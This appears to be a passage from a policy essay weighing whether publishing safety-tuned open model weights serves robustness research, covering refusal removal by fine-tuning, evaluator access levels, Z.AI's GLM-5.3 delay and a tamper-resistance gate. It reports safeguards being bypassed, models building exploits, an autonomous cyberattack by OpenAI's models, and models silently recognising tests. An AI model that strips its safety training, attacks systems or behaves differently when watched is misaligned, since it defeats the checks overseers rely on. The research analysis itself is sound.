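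Keeping such findings secret would have drawbacks too, because developers would have had less warning that their models' refusals were fragile, and somebody else might have found the method anyway. Lermen and colleagues published the cost of removal without the method, but Arditi's team could not do the same because their scientific result was itself most of the method.

### Looking for harm

Nathan Lambert, who found little public evidence of harm from GLM-5.3, argued in the same early October post that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden leap in risk. He said that people who warned of disaster had made a prediction that could be proved wrong.

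Two weeks later, a wave of severe software flaws emerged that some people called "Black October". The worst was in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and let an attacker take control of the computer running an unpatched site. On October 30, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote that he largely stood by it but was "nervous", and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

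The October flaws are poor evidence against open models. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and planned to have a fix in place before announcing it, but the plan partly failed when the news came out more than six hours early. Defenders using a closed model struggled to distribute repairs in time, and this would have happened even if nobody had ever published GLM-5.3. The episode did create an opportunity for anyone with a capable open model, since turning a known flaw into a working attack is easier than finding a new flaw.

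Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that in July Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to contain an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's models. These roles are the reverse of what critics of open release would expect.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, gives the best reason not to be reassured by the lack of cases. He argues that criminals already use AI to write malware and scripts, and that an open model close to the frontier lets them search for unknown flaws "in the shadows" and run long romance and investment scams with little human effort. Such private use is hard to trace. Saxe still wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models.

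Experiments confirm that the ability exists. Lambert describes how the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. He points out that finding the flaw is only one of several steps, and that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. In *a year to fix security*, jyn expects AI to find and fix flaws faster than people can, and thinks the hard part will be getting the fixes installed.

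None of these accounts identifies a serious attack that depended on an open model with its safety training removed. Nobody knows how much harm has gone untraced, so a developer deciding whether to release a model has to rely mainly on the measured abilities of models, which have risen quickly.

### False assurance

Publishing safety training could also do harm by making people think a model is safer than it is. A government might approve a release because the model refuses nearly every harmful request in the developer's tests, when it should have compared the model without its safety training to the alternatives.

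Developers' reports encourage this mistake. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had assessed weapons risks for its Llama models but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short safety section on topics such as fraud and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the refusals removed.

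A developer's precautions can reassure people without achieving much. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and Anthropic's researchers still got past them with simple techniques. The delay may have improved the model's behaviour for ordinary users, but it gave the public little reason to expect the model to resist misuse.

However, the worry applies to some audiences more than others. Someone who uses the original model as a homework helper is right to expect refusals, because nobody has tampered with that copy. As cfoster0 said of Llama 2, a model can behave well by default, as intended, even if other people can easily change it. The refusals give false assurance to a company that plans to train the model further and assumes they will last, and to anyone who judges the danger of a release by the refusal rate.

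Leaving out the safety training would be a bad way to correct the mistake, because it would make the danger obvious only by exposing ordinary users to it. Developers could instead publish results both with and without the refusals. The four researchers behind the toolkit have argued in a separate paper that AI companies should report both.

Misusers would learn from the second set of results which models are worth stripping of their safety training, but they can already find that out by trying. The results would be more useful to buyers and regulators, who usually cannot run such tests. They would also have to be available before release, because a warning after the weights are public can help defenders prepare but cannot undo the release.

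## Whether the research needs a public release

Outside testers who must finish before a model is released cannot use the released weights, so the developer must give them access in some other way. If that access is good enough, testing might not require a release. The argument for publishing safety-tuned models therefore depends on premise 5, that no less risky form of access would work as well.

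### What researchers do and the access it takes

Researchers who study robustness prompt a model, read its activations, compute gradients, change its weights, compare its base and tuned versions, and repeat experiments, sometimes years later. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight or each part of the input would raise or lower a score, such as the probability of a refusal. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, and researchers can use them in an automated search for hostile prompts to choose which words to try next.

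| Activity | Ordinary API | Fine-tuning API | Vetted access to the whole model | Partly protected release | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading activations | No | No | Yes | In the open part | Yes |
| Computing gradients | No | No | Yes | In the open part | Yes |
| Changing weights | No | Only with the developer's training methods | Yes | In the open part | Yes |
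| Comparing base and tuned versions | Answers only, if the developer offers both | Answers only, if the developer offers both | If the developer provides both | If the developer publishes both | If the developer publishes both |
| Repeating an experiment years later | Until the developer retires the model | Until the developer retires the model | While the developer keeps the model and allows access | If the protected part works without the developer | Yes |

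Vetted access here means that chosen outsiders can run any computation on a model while its weights stay on the developer's computers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access. White-box access lets a tester see and change everything inside the model, rather than see only prompts and answers as with black-box access. In the paper's comparison of techniques, de facto white-box access allows everything that full access does except copying the weights.

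One argument for deeper access is that prompting can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model can do no more than collect answers that show no pandering. Access to the model's activations would also let the auditor check whether they contain any sign of the user's politics. If they don't, the model has nothing to base its pandering on, which is stronger evidence than any number of good answers.

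Casper, Kolt and colleagues also want auditors to be able to use gradients to search for attacks, and to fine-tune a model to see whether abilities it seems to lack come back. They think this is worthwhile even for a model that the public will only reach through an API, because a better search finds more faults.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because tests of a system's answers work on any kind of model, create fewer risks than deeper access, and are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is a good argument when the concern is hostile prompts to a closed chatbot. It does not extend to tampering, because two models can give identical answers and still differ greatly in how quickly further training changes them.

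The whole case for deeper access is compatible with keeping the weights private. If premise 5 is true, it must be because of who gets access, for how long and on what terms.

### Fine-tuning APIs

Fine-tuning APIs have led to more findings about closed models than any other alternative to a public release. Researchers have used them to show that closed models' refusals are as easy to train away as those of open models. But they can only prompt the fine-tuned model, not see what changed inside it.

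The researcher also cannot usually choose the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, which rules out testing many defences. For example, Qi, Panda and colleagues protected refusals by adding to the loss a penalty for shifts in the first few words of an answer. An outsider could not have tried this through an ordinary fine-tuning API.

OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service shows how quickly this kind of access can disappear. According to the company's notice, quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, for instance, were scheduled for removal on October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026). A research team that finds something odd in such a model has to finish studying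 it by then.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a different use for these services, as a step before an open release. The developer would let people fine-tune the model without screening their data, since nobody will screen it once the weights are public, and would watch what they do with the model. This would suit researchers better than a commercial service, because they could test the model's own safety training without the company's filters.

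### Access for vetted outsiders

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for vetted access. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by industry researchers, 26 used only models built by the researchers' own organisations. Of the 18 papers by academics, 10 used only open models and 5 used only an API. The collection began with papers from five AI organisations, so it probably overstates how much of the field has inside access. It still shows how heavily academics depend on published weights.

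Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that they lacked information about models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF training and later learned that the model had never been trained with RLHF.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would offer:

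- information about each model's size, data and fine-tuning;
- the scores a model gives to each possible next word, and control over how it picks one;
- old versions that stay available after new ones appear;
- fine-tuning, with a clear account of the method;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning.

Old versions and model families would meet the table's needs for repeating experiments and for comparing base models with tuned ones. These core features do not include reading and changing a model's internals, although Bucknall and Trager expected that to become important. Bucknall also co-wrote the 2024 paper on audits, so the two proposals are not independent.

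In 2026, companies offer much less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators typically get access for days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

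Government institutes get more access than most outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they are known to be weak. This access is valuable for testing a closed service, but it doesn't let the institutes change the model's weights.

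Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must normally have independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, and must give those outsiders adequate access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the code's examples of such access, which include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is proven to be as safe as an existing one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They think companies could already offer fine-tuning on unscreened data without much security risk.

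Evaluators have a new reason to want access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so their answers alone are a poor guide to how they behave otherwise. It cited the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, which included altering the model's internal activations, as an example of what outside evaluators should be able to do.

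University researchers usually get much less. In July 2025, Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers gave them about $1,000 in API credit under its standard usage policies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Those policies can obstruct the work. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 LessWrong post, said cybersecurity safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their team's research, though the post's writer had not seen outside researchers complain that refusals were blocking them.

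The usual reason for caution is that an outsider could leak or misuse the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues propose several precautions. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They could also write their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. With either method, some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the two sides would need a way to settle disputes over what the auditor may see. According to the LessWrong post, the extra risk should be small if a company gives fine-tuning access to a fifth as many outsiders as employees.

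Vetted access could therefore support most robustness research, but companies have offered little of it. An advocate of open release can fairly say that premise 5 is true in practice. But a developer deciding whether to publish its own model cannot rely on this, because it could instead give outsiders vetted access to test the model's safety training.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, is meant to combine vetted testing with eventual openness. Z.AI tried it with GLM-5.3, starting with selected security partners when it announced the model on August 14, 2026. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. (Concordia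 AI had worked with Z.AI on a risk management framework.)

Z.AI published the weights on the evening of August 28, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The testers had ten working days, half the period that is appropriate under the European code.

ChinaTechNews reports that Z.AI added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to a private copy of the weights, so testing the screening and monitoring on Z.AI's servers could not show how that copy would behave.

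Either the partners did not find the weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers later exploited, or they found them and Z.AI published the weights anyway. Z.AI had announced at the start how long the delay would be, and it kept to that schedule. Testing before release protects the public only if a bad result can postpone or cancel the release, and it is hard for a company to do either once it has promised a date.

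The delay still gave the security partners a head start with the model, and Z.AI offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws, as Axios reported. But it did not replace testing by the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. According to IT Home, the licence for Z.AI's published weights requires a security review, but only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others.

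### Smaller models and models that researchers train

A developer could publish only its smaller models. Google, for example, releases the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its flagship. Gemma has been very useful to outsiders, who used it in the research on the first few words of an answer and on the directions behind refusals.

This option's weakness is that small models may lack the behaviour a researcher wants to study. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One of them studied how models keep track of what a variable such as x stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion weights struggled, which made the researcher doubt that the smaller model's inner workings were worth studying.

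Small models have improved a great deal since those interviews took place in 2023, which makes them better subjects for research but also more useful to criminals. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash while still holding back the full model. Even this smaller model has 320 billion weights, and one of Anthropic's researchers used it to build a working attack on Chrome. A developer that publishes only small models for safety's sake has to test what they can do, because a model's size is a poor guide to its capabilities.

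Researchers can also train their own models, as O'Brien and colleagues and Jain and colleagues did, which almost entirely avoids the question of release. But they cannot learn from these models how well a company's safety training holds up.

Outsiders also cannot set out to reproduce, in their own models, an effect that the developer did not foresee. Z.AI reports in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its cyber abilities "developed faster than we expected" in later training. Because the weights of both models are public, anyone with enough computing power can compare them and look for what changed.

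### Partly protected releases

Some researchers hope to publish most of a model and lock the part that keeps it safe. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume that users can retrain most of the weights while the provider protects a small safety-critical part, for instance by freezing or encrypting it.

Their protected part is a gate after the model's last main layer, designed to stop the model learning from harmful examples. It computes

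output = (h W hᵀ) × h

where h is the list of activations entering the gate, hᵀ is the same list written as a column, and W is a fixed table of numbers. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the gate only rescales h, and a second added component reverses the rescaling to keep the model's answers almost the same. The gate's real effect is on training. Every term in the gradient that passes back through it contains h multiplied by W or by W transposed. The provider chooses a W that makes these products close to zero for harmful examples. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training on those examples barely changes the layers before the gate. In practice, the gate blocks the gradient completely whenever a measure of this closeness falls below a set threshold.

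Across six combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning on harmful examples left the attack success rate close to its level before release. On one of the harder datasets, protecting the model with the gate reduced its usefulness more noticeably.

The result depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Huang and colleagues exclude any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or independently retrains the protected part. They also limit the attacker to supervised fine-tuning with about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. They justify the exclusions by arguing that such attacks need far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and that someone with those resources could build a harmful model directly. But the model's ordinary answers do not depend on the gate, so someone who removed it would lose little. The defense therefore works only if the provider can lock the gate in place, which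 the experiments assume and do not test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the gate as a finished product.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues review ways to enforce such a lock, none of which is ready for large models. A developer can keep a few layers on its own server, but sending data back and forth slows every answer, and attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, at least in the small models tested so far. Tying a model to approved hardware requires specialised equipment. Encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights works only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

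Even a working lock would be awkward for robustness research, because it would hide the part researchers most need to examine. If the hidden part ran on the developer's server, nobody could repeat an experiment after the developer switched the server off.

### Who chooses the testers

A developer that grants access can decide who tests its model and influence what they publish. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says that it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review is reasonable because a report could reveal a trade secret or a working attack. But the company being tested carries out the review, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

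People who test closed models without an invitation face other obstacles, such as the account flag that interrupted Fraser and colleagues' experiments. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* warns that researchers may face legal claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement, and mentions proposals for a "safe harbor" to protect them.

Nobody needs the developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. CAISI finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after its release (CAISI 2026). Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are a better example, because few companies would choose a commercial rival to examine their product. The developer, Z.AI, could not stop Anthropic from publishing an unflattering result, and anybody who suspected Anthropic of bias could check its findings.

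However, both of these assessments came too late to affect the release. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads by September 6, nine days after Z.AI published the weights. Some were surely repeat downloads, but no finding after that date could have recalled the copies already downloaded. Freedom to test also doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will do it. The many testers who are drawn to a famous model may all ignore an obscure one, whereas an invited auditor can at least be paid to finish the job.

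Releasing only the weights also leaves out much of what an auditor may need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues stress the value of training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor trace a fault to its cause. Few open-weight releases include these, but a developer can show them to a vetted auditor in confidence.

Testing can be independent without public weights, because somebody other than the developer could choose the testers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create a programme run by an independent intermediary. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point to financial auditing, where American law restricts conflicts of interest and auditors must follow common standards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI,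 calls for agreed levels of access and says that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations. These ideas are still mostly recommendations, but if governments adopted them, much of the argument that independent testing requires public weights would disappear.

### What only public weights allow

The strongest remaining argument for public weights is that researchers can still use them years later. Joad and colleagues were able to revise a 2024 finding two years later because the models were still available to download. A company could promise to preserve an old model for researchers, as Bucknall and Trager recommend, but it might break the promise, change its terms or go out of business. A national archive that held the weights and gave researchers access would be safer than a company's promise, though researchers would still need the archive's permission.

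Public weights also let in testers nobody would have thought to invite, and one of them may find an unusual attack that refutes a claim of tamper resistance. A developer could get much of this benefit by applying the same defence to a small, harmless model and publishing that, as academic researchers did with their hardened models. The result might not hold for the large model, but a defence that fails on the small one probably shouldn't be trusted on the large one.

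Some research, such as Han and Takahashi's survey of the versions that others made from Llama and Qwen, is about what happens to models after release. Such research requires public weights by definition, but it cannot be a reason to publish a new model, because without the release there would be no modified copies to worry about.

Llama 2-Chat and other models that are already public meet most of these needs for researchers studying ordinary refusals. A new release helps only if the model has something the older ones lack, and in a large model that may be the same ability that makes releasing it dangerous.
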